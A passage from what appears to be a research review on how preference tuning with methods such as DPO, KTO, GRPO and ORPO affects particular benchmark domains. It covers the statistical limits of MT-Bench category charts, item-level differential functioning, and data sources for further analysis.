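Small changes in such tables need careful interpretation because all of a model's results are compared with the same SFT score. For example, MuSR fell in eight of the ten comparisons, never by more than 2 points. The eight drops are not independent evidence, since an SFT score that was high by chance would make all five datasets appear to harm that model.

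A subject's share of a mixed dataset is a poor predictor of gains in that subject. ORPO has the highest share of mathematics, 29%, and gave the largest gains on GSM8K, but TuluDPO gave larger gains on MATH, a harder test. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the total number of mathematics examples matters more than their share. However, they report the share of mathematics in TuluDPO as 17% in one place and 5.3% in another. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs, so 17% would be about 46,000 mathematics examples and 5.3% about 14,000, compared with about 12,000 in ORPO. If 5.3% is correct, the difference between the two datasets is too small to explain the results convincingly.

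They also built a filtered mixture of 170,000 pairs, a quarter of them on mathematics. Tuning on it instead of TuluDPO raised Qwen's MATH score from 43.1% to 47.6% but lowered Llama's from 22.7% to 21.2%. The filter also changed the quality of the examples and the balance of other subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mathematics. It does show that a mixture tested on one model may not work the same way on another.

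Another approach is to take all the preferences from one domain and test the model in a second. Karouzos and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then on preferences about Reddit summaries. With KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, the win rate against human summaries rose from 59.6% to 81.1% on Reddit and from 36.1% to 51.1% on news. In logits, the win rate rose more on Reddit, where the preferences came from, than on news (1.07 versus 0.62).

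GRPO produced the opposite pattern in the same model, raising the win rate by 3 points on Reddit and 23 on news. In OLMo-3-7B, however, GRPO raised it more on Reddit, by 8 points compared with 4 on news. The effect of the preference data's domain depends on the training method and the model.

In Yuan's experiment, too, the training data did not predict which tasks would get worse. About a third of the preference pairs were tool calls, yet tool calls got worse. No pairs covered extraction or routing, but only routing collapsed. Yuan suggests that the many pairs favouring long analytical answers conflicted with routing's one-label format. Extraction may have avoided a collapse because at least half its items share a company and filing section with the preference data. Three tasks are too few to choose between these explanations.

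### Early MT-Bench category charts

The original MT-Bench category chart, from 2023, is the comparison of LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B described earlier, which involved no preference tuning. With ten questions and one judge, a gain must exceed a floor of roughly 30 points to be distinguishable from noise. The gains in STEM (40 points) and coding (35) exceed it, while those in writing (25) and mathematics (10) do not. A difference between the gains of two categories must be larger, about 42 points, so the 30-point gap between STEM and mathematics is too small. The 30-point floor is somewhat too strict here because the chart averages over several opponents, but that averaging does not increase the number of questions.

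For a chart of ratings before and after DPO or RLHF, the earlier minimum size for a domain effect was about 1.2 points. If the analyst picks the most extreme of the eight categories, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to about 1.7 points.

These differences are large compared with the overall gains of the period. In the 2024 study that trained models on a judge's estimated preferences, DPO raised Alpaca-7B's overall score by 0.74 points. A category named in advance would have had to gain more than 1.9 points, or fall by about half a point, to stand out from that average. Most overall gains were smaller still, so a bulge or dent in such a chart would have to be very large to stand out.

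### The missing test of single items

No published study appears to have tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between preference-tuned and untuned models on a chat benchmark, so we don't yet know whether tuning makes particular chat questions unusually easy or hard. The existing studies compare other groups. Stewart and colleagues compare developers, Zeinfeld and colleagues compare students with chatbots, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares translations.

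Work on model families suggests that DIF from tuning could matter when models have similar scores. Zheng and Yang cut each of five benchmarks in half, keeping the items with the least DIF while preserving the balance of topics and difficulty. They then looked at pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one point of each other. On four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs changed order, compared with 11% to 25% when the half was chosen at random. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the low-DIF half did not reorder more pairs than a random half. If tuning causes DIF on a similar scale, a gain of less than a point could easily depend on which questions the benchmark includes.

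Three public sources could support part of the missing analysis:

| Source | What it contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RouterEval | Item-level answers from thousands of models, including on IFEval, MATH and BBH | No open-ended chat |
| AIMS's MT-Bench page | GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models on 80 conversations | Too few models, and not designed as matched pairs |
| Yuan's release | 40 saved training checkpoints, 480 test items and the scoring program | One model and three narrow tasks |

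An analyst could apply Zheng and Yang's method to RouterEval, replacing the family labels with training stages. This would require model cards that show which models had preference tuning and which had only SFT.

The MT-Bench ratings cover the right kind of question, but they are too sparse to test single items for differential item functioning (DIF). Even if half of the 34 models were preference-tuned, the 95% interval for one item's DIF would be at least ±1.3 logits. AIMS also lists permission to redistribute the data as "pending clarification".

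New answers from open checkpoints would be better. The pipelines listed earlier include fourteen matched pairs, and having every checkpoint answer each of Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts once would produce 21,000 answers. Under the earlier planning assumptions (τ = 0.8 and ω = 0.3), the gap between the gains on its hard and creative-writing prompts would have a standard error of about 0.14 logits, or 0.19 if the related pairs provide only as much information as seven independent ones. The chance of detecting a true gap of half a logit would be between 75% and 94%.

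Testing single items would take more answers. With one answer per checkpoint, the shift on one prompt has a standard error of about 0.76 logits, assuming the shift is the same in every pair. Five answers per checkpoint would reduce this to 0.34 but bring the total to 105,000 answers.
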